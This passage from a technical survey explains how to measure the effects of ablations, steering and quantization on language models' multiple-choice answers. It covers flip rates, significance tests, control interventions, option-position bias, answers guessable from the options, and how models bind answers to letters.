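| Flip rate, initially wrong | (40 + 20) / 300 | 20% | How often did the model abandon a wrong answer? |
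| Excess over a control that flips 5% | 12 − 5 | 7 points | How many more answers changed than under an arbitrary disturbance? |

Researchers checking an ablation for damage mainly need the net accuracy change, but those testing whether it affects the model's answers need the flip rate, which counts both the 40 answers that improved and the 60 that got worse.

The change in accuracy can be much smaller than the number of answers that changed. The largest comparisons come from work on quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Quantization alters the whole model instead of one feature, but researchers compare the answers before and after in the same way. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, reduced Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model that picks one option from a fixed set, to 4 bits per weight and compared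 its answers to 31,275 questions. The number of right answers fell by six. But 436 answers went from right to wrong, so 430 must have gone from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another, about 1,000 answers changed. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In 145 of them the two accuracies were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

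Papers also differ in how they define a flip. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counts only changes between right and wrong, which would make the flip rate in the example 10 percent instead of 12. Adding changes from one wrong option to another raised its figures by 19 percent on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, and by 43 percent on MMLU. There is no good reason to leave these changes out when testing whether a feature affects the answer. The two definitions give the same result on True/False questions, which have only one wrong answer.

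Initially wrong answers usually flip more often than right ones. When Dutta and colleagues quantized Llama 2 13B Chat to 4 bits, 8.7 percent of its right answers on MMLU changed, as did 16.9 percent of its wrong ones. They attribute the difference to the chosen option having a narrower lead when the model is wrong. The overall flip rate therefore depends on the model's initial accuracy. At the example's rates of 8.6 percent for right answers and 20 percent for wrong ones, a model with 90 percent accuracy would flip 9.7 percent of its answers, and a model with 50 percent accuracy would flip 14.3 percent.

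### How certain the accuracy change is

A loss of 2 points on 1,000 questions could be an accident of which questions were in the set. To calculate an interval, give each question a value $D$ of −1 if it went from right to wrong, +1 if it went from wrong to right and 0 otherwise. Write $b = 60$ for the losses, $c = 40$ for the gains and $N = 1{,}000$. The mean of $D$ is the accuracy change, and its standard error is

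$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{b+c}{N} - \left(\frac{b-c}{N}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1 - 0.0004}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.0100.$$

The 95 percent interval is $-2.0 \pm 1.96 \times 1.0$ points, or −3.96 to −0.04, which just excludes zero.

This calculation is paired, meaning that it compares each question with itself. If the experimenter treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval would run from −6.1 to +2.1. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, warn against that mistake because it can hide real losses. They recommend a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose score changed. If the intervention had no net effect on accuracy, losses and gains would be equally likely, and the statistic

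$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{20^2}{100} = 4.0$$

would exceed 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. The example passes, but barely. A common continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring, lowers the statistic to 3.61, and the result is no longer significant.

The same 2-point loss can be much more or less convincing. With 20 losses and no gains the statistic is 20. With 260 losses and 240 gains it is 0.8. Kübler and colleagues express this with the share $p$ of questions whose score changes and the share $q$ of those changes that are losses:

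$$\text{accuracy loss} = p\,(2q - 1).$$

In the example, $p = 0.10$ and $q = 0.60$, which gives 0.02.

They use this to criticise the flip rate as a test for damage. On 25,282 questions from six benchmarks in mixed formats, one 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct changed the score on 8.7 percent of questions without any detectable loss of accuracy. Another version, which stored the model's attention data at lower precision, changed the score on 9.0 percent, and its accuracy fell by 0.79 points, far more than chance would explain. The criticism is right about damage, but it doesn't apply to a test of whether a feature affects answers, because an answer that improves is also evidence of an effect.

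A non-significant test does not show that an intervention is harmless, because a small enough set of questions will fail to detect anything. Singh recommends choosing a tolerance $m$ in advance and testing whether the change is smaller than that. With the usual 5 percent error rate and an 80 percent chance of success, the number of questions needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{p}}{m}\right)^2,$$

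if the true change is zero, and more if it isn't. With $p = 0.10$ and a tolerance of 2 points, that is 1,546 questions, so the 1,000 in the example would be too few even for an ablation that did no damage. For MMLU, at the rate of change typical of compressed models, Singh calculates 2,164.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Statements written from one template about different cities are not independent, so the formulas can underestimate the uncertainty.

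### Correcting for guesses

Some of the 700 right answers may be lucky. The standard correction assumes that the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and picks at random among the $m$ options on the remaining questions, so that its accuracy is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad k = \frac{a - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

For $a = 0.70$ and four options, $k = 0.60$. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would answer 600 correctly without guessing and get another 100 right by guessing on the remaining 400. After the ablation, $k$ is 0.573, so the corrected loss is 2.7 points instead of 2.0. The correction multiplies every accuracy change and its interval by 4/3, so it can't make an insignificant change significant.

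Under the guessing model, many answers could also flip without any loss of knowledge. Suppose an intervention only made the model guess again on the 400 questions it had guessed on. On average, 75 correct guesses would become wrong, 75 wrong guesses would become correct, and 150 would move from one wrong option to another. The flip rate would be 30 percent, and expected accuracy would not change.

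Real models don't guess evenly among the options. A wrong answer that changes can move to any of three other options, so if it moved at random it would become correct a third of the time. In the example, two thirds of the changed wrong answers become correct, and Dutta and colleagues also report that the share is typically above a third, since the remaining options are not equally likely. Models often have partial knowledge that favours some options, so $k$ is better read as a rescaled accuracy than as a count of known answers.

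### Changes that don't flip an answer

The flip rate depends on how close the answers were before the intervention as well as on how strongly the intervention acts. If the margin between the model's answer and the next most likely option fell from 3 to 1 on all 1,000 questions, the flip rate would be zero, even though the odds favouring the model's answer over that option would have fallen from about 20:1 to less than 3:1. On a question that starts with a margin of 0.1, a fall of 0.2 is enough to flip the answer.

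The average margin change avoids this problem, but a few very large shifts can dominate it, and opposite shifts can cancel. If an ablation pushes the model towards True on half the questions and towards False on the other half by the same amount, the average True-minus-False margin doesn't change. Measuring each margin as the model's baseline answer minus the other answer prevents that cancellation, because weakening the baseline answer then counts as a fall whether that answer was True or False.

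### Subtracting a control

Some answers can change even when nobody intervenes, so the baseline flip rate should not be assumed to be zero. Computers round numbers at every step, and small differences in the order of operations can change the answer when two options are nearly tied. When Kübler and colleagues ran the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice with the same command, 1.3 percent of its scores changed. Changing the software, the hardware or the number of processors altered 2.4 to 2.8 percent of them.

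Blagojevich and Sunderland measured how restarting the server, changing the batch size or switching software affected answers to 2,400 fixed-choice questions, using the 27-billion-parameter Clef and a 9-billion-parameter sibling. These changes flipped between 0 and 0.92 percent of answers. An 8-bit version of the larger model flipped 25 answers, while two launches of one 4-bit version with identical settings differed on 22, a difference well within chance. An ablation that flips 1 percent of answers could therefore reflect only rounding, unless the baseline and the ablated model run with the same software and batch size and rerunning the unmodified model gives identical answers.

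A control intervention tests whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the answers. In the example, the control flips 50 answers and the ablation flips 120, an excess of 7 percentage points. The difference of 70 is not necessarily the number of answers that changed because of the feature. The number that flip under the ablation alone ranges from 70, if all 50 questions that flip under the control also flip under the ablation, to 120, if none do. The paired 95 percent interval for the excess also depends on this overlap. It is 5.4 to 8.6 points with complete overlap and 4.5 to 9.5 with none.

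A control can itself raise or lower the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), researchers steered an OLMo model towards and away from an outcome labelled SOCIAL, which they measured in generated outputs instead of fixed answers. At one steering strength, a random direction lowered the outcome by 6.6 points. Compared with that random direction, steering towards the outcome raised it by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the rise was 17.1 points and the fall was 24.4, so whether steering towards or away seems more effective depends on the comparison. One random direction is not enough to tell whether others would also have lowered the outcome. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) adjusts its margin changes using five random directions, each the same length as the steering vector.

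Equal length doesn't guarantee an equal disturbance, since a model may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match controls by their effect on unrelated prompts instead. They adjust the strength of each direction until

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{KL}\left(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

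lies between 0.09 and 0.11. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the steered next-token probabilities have moved from the original ones. A control matched only by the number of features can be much too gentle: the 16 random features that Tiwari and colleagues removed barely affected the next-token probabilities, so their 1 percent flip rate doesn't show what an equally large disturbance would do.

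The conclusion a test supports depends on how researchers construct the control. Luo, Liang and Xuan tested a steering vector against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, on 128 forced-choice questions with Qwen3-14B. The vector shifted the margin by 4.23 on average. This is more than an arbitrary direction would be expected to do, since none of 320 random directions shifted the margin as much and 95 percent of them shifted it by less than 2.35.

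They also built 320 stricter controls. Each was an average of the same differences between paired examples used for the steering vector, but with the signs of a random selection reversed. If the vector beat these controls, that would show that its effect depends on which example in a pair is sycophantic. Four controls beat the vector, enough for it to fail the test at the chosen 1 percent level. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the vector, with cosines above 0.80 (1 means identical directions). The random signs had by chance recreated much of the original vector, so the failure doesn't show that the vector's effect is unrelated to sycophancy.

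### Questions left out of the count

A flip rate can change with the set of questions counted, even when the model's behaviour doesn't. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ten times on MMLU-Pro, with some randomness in its answers, and identified questions whose score never changed. They suggest removing these to save time. A 4-bit version of the model scored differently on 20.6 percent of the full 12,032 questions and on 31.1 percent of the 6,807 in the reduced set. The reduced set can still be used to test whether the model got worse, because stable questions contribute almost nothing to that test, but its flip rate doesn't apply to the full benchmark.

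Researchers often count only questions that the model first got right, so that the intervention has some knowledge to disrupt. Accuracy on these questions starts at 100 percent and can only fall. In the example it drops to 91.4 percent, and the 40 gains are not counted. An intervention that only made the model guess again would lower accuracy to 89.3 percent, so a control has to be scored on the same 700 questions. The rule for choosing the questions also matters. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports a flip rate of 1.5 percent on the five problems that all 14 of its models solved and 5.5 percent on the 224 that at least ten solved.

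Counting only questions whose answers a hint has already changed has the opposite effect, because it selects answers that are known to be changeable. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, did this with four-option medical questions and found that adding a vector reproduced 63 to 82 percent of the changes that a false hint had caused. Suppose a hint changes 200 of the 1,000 answers in the example and a vector reproduces 150 of those changes. The reported figure would be 75 percent, but the vector has been shown to change only 15 percent of all the answers, and its effect on the other 800 is unknown.

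Replies that the readout can't parse raise a similar problem. Suppose the ablation also makes 50 replies unreadable, all on questions whose answers were unchanged in the original count. Dropping them gives a flip rate of 120/950, or 12.6 percent. Counting them as changes gives 170/1,000, or 17 percent. If 35 of the 50 were correct before the ablation, marking them wrong makes the accuracy loss 5.5 points, whereas dropping them from both runs makes it 2.1 points.

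Unreadable replies can be counted or dropped, and neither choice is always correct. An unreadable reply is a real change in behaviour, but it may mean only that the model can no longer produce a letter. Dropping these replies is risky if the ablation breaks the output mainly on questions where the feature matters, because the count then excludes the most affected questions. Tiwari and colleagues apply the restriction to whole interventions, interpreting an ablation's effect only if the answers remain valid. In other experiments, such a rule could exclude the strongest interventions and make the effects look smaller than they are. Reporting the number of unreadable replies separately lets readers calculate the rate either way.

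The number of replies counted as unreadable also depends on the extraction rule. When Singh applied two rules to the same GSM8K outputs from an unmodified model, accuracy was 23.2 percent with one and 56.6 percent with the other.

### Questions used to choose the intervention

Before the final test, experimenters usually try many features, layers or strengths and keep whichever works best. If they then report its effect on the same questions they used to choose it, the figure will tend to be too large. Suppose an ablation has no specific effect at any of 20 layers and, like the control, flips 5 percent of answers on average at each. With 100 questions and independent chance variation between layers, the highest of the 20 counts will average about 9. The experimenter would then report an excess of about 4 points for a layer that is no different from the others, and the excess would tend to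 be larger after a search through thousands of features.

A paired interval from the same questions used to choose the layer doesn't correct for that choice, because it is calculated as if the layer had been fixed in advance. Choosing everything on one set of questions and testing it once on another avoids the problem. As a check, Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half of their statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating the features with large probe weights flipped 8.5 percent of the held-out answers, compared with 1.0 percent for random features, so reuse of the same statements can't explain the difference.

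*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) separates the stages more fully. Raj steers four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven behaviours and scores each behaviour by the probability of one of two opposed answers. For sycophancy, Raj uses 900 examples to build the steering vector, another 300 to choose the layer and compare strengths, and a further 300 to test the final setting. Raj checks for lost accuracy on separate benchmark questions, again using one set to choose the strength and another for the test.

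The behavioural effects carried over well from the selection questions to the test questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945. But when Raj allowed a loss of at most 1 percentage point on each benchmark, only 37.5 percent of the chosen settings met both the behavioural and the accuracy requirements on new questions. Some settings may have failed because the accuracy estimates were imprecise. A setting passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its change in accuracy stays within the limit. With 1,500 questions, that end lies about 1 point below the measured change if steering alters 5 percent of the scores, so a harmless setting could easily fail.

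## Option bias, guessable answers and ceiling scores

More questions and a separate test set make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct for faults in the questions. A model may choose an option because of its letter, or find the right option without using the question. Some answer keys are wrong, and on some question sets models already get almost everything right. These faults can make a feature look like knowledge when it isn't, or hide a real effect.

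### Preferences for a letter or position

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were A. heat, B. light, C. solar and D. electrical, and the model answered A. They then rotated the options so that "heat" stood at B, C and D in turn. The model still answered A each time, so it was right only in the original order. In the other three orders, the letter for "heat" still had 32 to 44 percent of the probability over the four letters.

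The team gave 41 open-weight models the questions from 12 benchmarks, with the answer options in every rotation, and took the most probable letter as the answer. They counted a question as flipping if the text of the chosen option changed between rotations. Unlike the flip rate under an intervention, they measured this order flip rate, $F$, without changing the activations.

Over a full set of rotations, each of the $K$ options appears once at every letter. A question whose answer doesn't depend on the order therefore adds equally to every letter's total, and only flipping questions can make the totals uneven. If $f_r$ is the share of all answers that fall on letter $r$, and $g_r$ is the same share among flipping questions only, then

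$$f_r - \frac{1}{K} = F\left(g_r - \frac{1}{K}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{SD}(f) = F \times \text{SD}(g).$$

Ok and colleagues call $\text{SD}(g)$ the positional skew. Suppose one model flips on 20 percent of four-option questions and chooses A for 40 percent of its answers to those questions. Another flips on 10 percent and chooses A for 55 percent of its answers to those. Both choose A for 28 percent of all answers, so a bias score based on the totals is the same for both.

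More accurate models change their answers less often when the options are reordered. Across the 446 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the rank correlation between accuracy and the order flip rate $F$ is −0.95. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because a question whose answer changes must be wrong in at least one order. $F$ therefore can't exceed $K(1-a)$ for accuracy $a$, which is 20 percent for a model that gets 95 percent of four-option questions right. But the correlation is still −0.88 on four-option benchmarks where accuracy is 75 percent or less, and there the limit is at least 100 percent and doesn't constrain $F$.

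Flips are also concentrated on questions where the two most probable letters are nearly tied. The gap between those letters in the original order separates flipping questions from stable ones with a median AUC of 0.85 (chance is 0.5). The skew depends more on the letters themselves, since answers that flip tend to land on letters the model favours on other questions.

If an ablation mostly flips answers that also flip when the options are reordered, it may have only disturbed close decisions. Comparing it with a control intervention on the same questions would help show whether it did more than that.

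An intervention can also act on the letters alone. Suppose an ablation raises the logit of A on every question and does nothing else. It corrects some answers where A is right and had narrowly lost, and spoils others where A is wrong and had narrowly lost. Say it corrects 8 percent of the questions whose answer is A and spoils 4 percent of the rest. The effect on 1,000 questions then depends on the answer key:

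| Questions whose right answer is A | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Accuracy change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 40 | 20 | +2 points |
| 250 | 20 | 30 | −1 point |
| 0 | 0 | 40 | −4 points |

Ok and colleagues adjusted only the output probabilities. Dividing out each model's estimated letter preferences raised accuracy by 0.47 points on average, while dividing out the same preferences after assigning them to the wrong letters lowered it by 0.58 points. Changing which letter held the right answers had a much larger effect. On benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy was an average of 16.7 points higher when every right answer was at the best letter than when every right answer was at the worst.

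Some closed models are much less sensitive to option order. On 535 MMLU questions, gpt-6.1-sol changed its answer 1.6 percent of the time when the options were reordered and 1.7 percent of the time when given the same prompt again. For gpt-6-luna the figures were 21.0 and 16.8 percent, so reordering added 4.2 percentage points. However, tests on activations need open models, so they can't use these closed ones.

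### Patterns in the worked examples

Many prompts include a few solved questions before the one to be answered, and the answer letters in these examples can influence the model's answer. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, isolated this effect with NonsenseQA, 1,000 four-option questions made of random words. Each has a randomly chosen "right" answer, so a model should score about 25 percent. They gave 13 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters five solved examples, then moved the right answer to the same position in every question, including the examples.

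With ordinary letters, average accuracy ranged from 40 percent for Ministral-3-8B to 95 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, whose written reasoning referred explicitly to the answers in the examples. The questions could not be answered from knowledge, so the models must have been using the pattern. Ablating a feature that encodes this pattern could lower accuracy by up to 70 points without affecting the model's knowledge.

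When the right answers stayed at random positions, all models scored around 25 percent according to the paper's text, but 34 to 99 percent according to its table. The text is more plausible, since a random answer key could not produce a score of 99 percent.

Nowak and colleagues propose replacing all the letters with dashes and having the model write out its chosen option in full. A small embedding model then finds the option closest in meaning to the reply. On NonsenseQA this brought the averages down to between 27 and 54 percent, with GPT-OSS-20B still the highest. Writing out the option contributed more to the improvement than the dashes did.

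Across five real benchmarks, the protocol cut the variance in accuracy between answer positions to about a third. It made almost no difference on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. GPT-OSS-20B's average accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, fell from 82.7 to 72.3 percent. With the options in their original order, it fell only from 74.3 to 72.2 percent, so most of the larger drop was probably due to the model losing the advantage it had gained from the pattern in the examples.

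Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol isn't designed to remove a preference for a position. It also complicates tests on activations, because there is no longer a single answer token at which to measure a margin.

### Reordering and correcting for letters

If the experimenter keeps the letters, there are two common corrections. PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues, estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides the letter probabilities by that estimate. The other method asks each question in the given order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities of each option's text. Ok and colleagues compared them on benchmarks with at least three options:

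| Correction | Accuracy gap between best and worst letter | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Change in accuracy | Change in share with one stable wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.7 points | – | – | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 3.5% | 2.7% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal | 8.2 points | 15.9% | 0.9% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
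| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 points | 16.7% | 1.0% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe and reversal look similar on the accuracy gap, but PriDe barely changes how many questions flip. Reversal makes answers much more stable, though about two in five of the questions that stop flipping end up with a wrong answer.

Reversal also leaves some letter preferences in place. It moves the option at A to D and the option at B to C, so each option's combined score includes the preferences for both of its letters. A steady decline in preference from A to D cancels out, but a preference for A alone still favours the options that appear at A and D over those at B and C.

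Summing each option's log-probabilities over all four rotations would cancel any letter preference that stays the same across orders, since every option then receives the sum of all four letter preferences. This takes four passes instead of one, and it may not remove a preference that changes with the order.

In an ablation experiment, these corrections can remove the effect that the experimenter needs to see. Ok and colleagues added artificial letter preferences to the stored logits of MMLU questions, and PriDe largely removed them after re-estimating the preferences. The same procedure would make an ablation look harmless if its only effect were to make A more likely. It is therefore worth reporting the uncorrected answers too, and recording both the letter and the text that each answer moved to. If answers move to A whatever text it contains, the ablation probably changed the model's preference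 for the letter. Correcting the output also doesn't show where the preference arises, although other researchers have reduced it by changing attention heads.

### Questions that models can answer from the options

Rotating the options doesn't help if the options give the answer away. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" without the question. It chose the car engine as the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. That was the right answer to the missing question, which asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat. When they replaced "car engine" with "gas stove", the model picked the glass bottle, which was wrong.

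The standard test for guessable answers removes the question and keeps the lettered options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) compares accuracy on this test with the accuracy of always choosing the most common correct letter, which is a better baseline than 25 percent if some letters are correct more often than others. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger ran the test on 12 models, with 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance without the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC. On SuperGPQA, some models scored about the same with and without the question when they did not reason before answering.

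Another baseline ignores the question and picks the option that was most often correct in the training data. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) describes such a rule, which scored 28.1 percent on 3,842 test questions, where chance was 25.0 percent. The paper also pairs each question with the options of a different question as a control. A system that depends on the question should then fall to chance, while one that recognises options that look right can stay above it.

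These cues can mislead a test of an internal feature. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur and colleagues write, in their critique of the multiple-choice format, that HellaSwag has the highest known accuracy from options alone. A probe trained on such questions to separate right options from wrong ones may learn to detect human writing. If the model also uses that cue, ablating the feature the probe finds will lower accuracy, while ablating random directions may not. The feature would then pass the usual tests and look like knowledge of the right answer.

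Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measure how much the options contribute to a decision. They score each option by its log-probability, once with the question and once with the question left blank. For the two leading options, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference in scores then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{options}} = s(x_1 \mid C) - s(x_2 \mid C), \qquad \Delta_{\text{question}} = \left[s(x_1 \mid Q,C) - s(x_2 \mid Q,C)\right] - \Delta_{\text{options}},$$

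where $Q$ is the question and $C$ the set of options. They call a decision choice-sensitive if $\Delta_{\text{options}}$ is the larger part. On HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, this was true of roughly 20 to 40 percent of decisions when the prompt listed the options, and 50 to 60 percent with cloze scoring.

These percentages don't mean that the model ignored the question. If the options contribute 1.1 to the difference and the question contributes 1.0, the decision counts as choice-sensitive even though almost half of the difference came from the question. The split also assumes that the model treats the options the same way with or without the question.

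The same comparison could be useful in an ablation experiment. If an ablation lowers the right answer's lead by 0.8 both with the question present and with it blank, the feature probably concerns the options. If the lead changes only when the question is present, the feature is more likely to help the model match the question to the options.

### Why options-only success is not proof of cheating

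A model that can answer from the options alone may still use the question when it is present. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with pairs of questions that have the same two options but different right answers. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "rain". One question asks what some aerosols block to decrease temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that uses only the options can't tell the two questions apart, so it can't do better than chance over the set.

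They built 820 such questions from six commonsense benchmarks and tested 12 models. If a model's high score came from the options, the model should rank lower on the paired questions. The rankings hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.88 with five worked examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. Assuming no ties, four of the 66 pairs of models changed order with five examples, and three did with ten.

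The unchanged ranking is good evidence that shortcuts don't explain which models do best. It is weaker evidence about how much any one model relies on them, because the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on them equally. For a test of a feature, accuracy on the pairs is more informative than the ranking. A general preference for "the sun" helps with one question in a pair and hurts with the other, so there is no inherent reason for accuracy to fall when an ablation removes only that preference.

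Answering correctly from the options alone can also require real knowledge. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger examined 180 written reasoning traces on ARC from three models. Some traces relied on superficial cues, but others recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model tried to reconstruct the question, its guess matched the original in meaning 83 percent of the time if it chose the right option and 9 percent if it chose a wrong one. They couldn't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, although none of the reconstructions matched word for word.

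An options-only baseline therefore identifies questions to examine more closely but doesn't show how the model answers them. Removing every question that a model answers correctly from the options alone would also remove some that it guessed by luck and some on which it used relevant knowledge. Paired questions avoid this problem but are harder to produce, and Balepur and Rudinger's questions have only two options each.

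### Wrong keys and questions seen in training

Balepur and colleagues' critique reproduces an MMLU question asking how many energy levels the manganese nuclide ⁵⁵Mn has, with the options 3, 5, 8 and 4. The marked answer is 3, but the question cannot be answered as written. Other questions have a wrong answer marked as correct, have several right answers, or lack context.

If the model represents the right answer but the answer key is wrong, an ablation that removes this information can raise the model's score. The flip rate over all questions, meaning the share of answers that the ablation changes, avoids this problem because it needs no key. The problem returns if the experimenter counts only questions that the model got right before the ablation, because the key determines which questions those are.

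One repair is to check the questions against educators' rules for writing exams, such as having exactly one correct option. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can help find questions that may be flawed. It uses models' answers to estimate each model's ability, each question's difficulty and how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. If weak models do better on a question than strong ones, the answer key may be wrong. Some disagreements about the answer have no correct resolution, though. The critique describes a study of commonsense questions in which people rated a supposedly wrong option as the most plausible more than 20 percent of the time.

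Models may also have seen the questions during training. The critique cites an estimate that GPT-3 had seen 45 percent of the test set of RACE, a reading comprehension benchmark. A feature that helps a model recognise a familiar question could then be mistaken for knowledge of the subject. Reordering the options can reveal that a model memorised the letter of the correct answer, but not that it memorised the answer's text.

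New questions are a better remedy, and they suit interpretability research well. An open-weight model doesn't change after its release, so questions written later can't have been in its training data, though they can still closely resemble older questions.

### Scores too high or too low to show an effect

OpenAI's September 2026 page "GPT-6 Astra" reports 96 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. That leaves about eight wrong answers that a change to the model could correct. If the answer key were wrong on four questions, half of those eight answers might already be right.

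High accuracy also limits how many answers can change in total. When an answer changes, at most one of the two versions is right, so each flip involves an error before the intervention, after it or both times. With accuracy $a$ before and $a'$ after, and every question counted,

$$\text{flip rate} \leq (1-a) + (1-a').$$

If a model scores 97 percent both before and after an intervention, at most 6 percent of its answers can have changed. If it scores 70 percent both times, the limit is 60 percent. An ablation can still turn many right answers wrong in a model that starts at 97 percent, but an intervention meant to improve that model can correct at most 3 percent of its answers.

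Most tests on activations use much weaker models than GPT-6 Astra, and which benchmarks are too easy for them varies. Nowak and colleagues report these accuracies with ordinary letters, averaged over different positions of the right answer:

| Model | ARC | CommonsenseQA | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.5 | 76.9 | 40.8 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.3 | 85.0 | 61.7 | 39.6 |
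| Gemma-3-12B | 95.9 | 81.7 | 49.2 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.6 | 82.5 | 57.5 | 40.4 |
| Guessing | 25 | 20 | 10 | 25 |

The GPQA column isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's figure, because Diamond is a subset of GPQA. Qwen3-8B is already close to the ceiling on ARC, so an ablation there can correct few errors. Llama 3.1 8B scores barely above guessing on GPQA, which leaves little knowledge for an ablation to remove. MMLU-Pro leaves room for all four models' scores to rise or fall, but the dash protocol reduced the effect of answer position least on that benchmark.

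Questions of intermediate difficulty are more sensitive to small changes. In a common version of item response theory, a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d(\theta-b)}},$$

where $d$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A small change in ability changes $p$ in proportion to $d\,p(1-p)$. For the same $d$, the effect is about five times as large at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.95$.

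The difficulty has to suit the model under test, since a question that is easy for GPT-6 Astra may be far too hard for Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing questions on which the model itself has a small margin selects near-ties, where the model's answer flips when someone reorders the options. Estimating difficulty from other models of similar ability avoids selecting directly on that margin, but moderately difficult questions will still include more close decisions than easy ones.

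## How language models arrive at a lettered answer

A lettered question gives a model two tasks: choosing an option and printing the letter beside it. Researchers call the link between the chosen text and its letter symbol binding. An intervention can change the answer at either step, and accuracy alone doesn't show which. Suppose a model chooses the right text with probability $c$ and binds its choice correctly with probability $b$, and that when binding fails it prints one of the other three letters at random. Its accuracy on four-option questions is then

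$$a = cb + \frac{(1-c)(1-b)}{3}.$$

With $c = 0.80$ and perfect binding, accuracy is 80 percent. An ablation that lowers $c$ to 0.65 and one that lowers $b$ to 0.80 each reduce accuracy to about 65 percent, but only the first affects the model's knowledge of the subject.

### Models that know the text but miss the letter

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a 2023 study of DeepMind's Chinchilla, provides the clearest early evidence that choosing an answer and giving its letter are separate tasks. The study tested three sizes of the model on MMLU questions after five worked examples, and scored each size once by letter and once by the text of the options.

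| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model has some relevant knowledge but can't express it as a letter. The team also built questions that need no knowledge, where the model only has to find the option containing a given token. Only the largest model did better than chance on these. The 7-billion-parameter model's letter accuracy was already at chance, so ablating a feature in it and counting correct letters would show no loss of knowledge even if the feature mattered.

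Many smaller models have since learned to bind letters to answers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested Olmo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 105 four-option questions that state the answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Without options, every model produced the right colour every time. With options, most could also give the right letter, but some could not, and those failures must come from the format. During Olmo 7B's training, its letter accuracy on the colour questions rose from near chance to nearly 100 percent between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, while it still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

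Even a model that usually matches answers to their letters correctly may output a letter that doesn't reflect everything it has computed. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) takes the answer from selected attention heads instead of the output letter, and reports gains of up to 16 percent for LLaMA on common multiple-choice benchmarks.

### The heads that carry the letter

An attention layer consists of many heads working in parallel. Each head compares a query vector $q$ from the current position with a key vector $k_i$ from every position up to that one, then adds up their value vectors $v_i$, weighted by how well query and key match:

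$$\text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto e^{q \cdot k_i}.$$

(This leaves out a scaling factor and the final projection.) Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each. Using 128 MMLU questions, the DeepMind team calculated how much each head and MLP directly raised the logit of the correct letter relative to the average logit of the four letters. 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80 percent of the total positive effect. When the team replaced the activations of all 45 components with those from a run on a different question, the model mostly gave the other question's answer.

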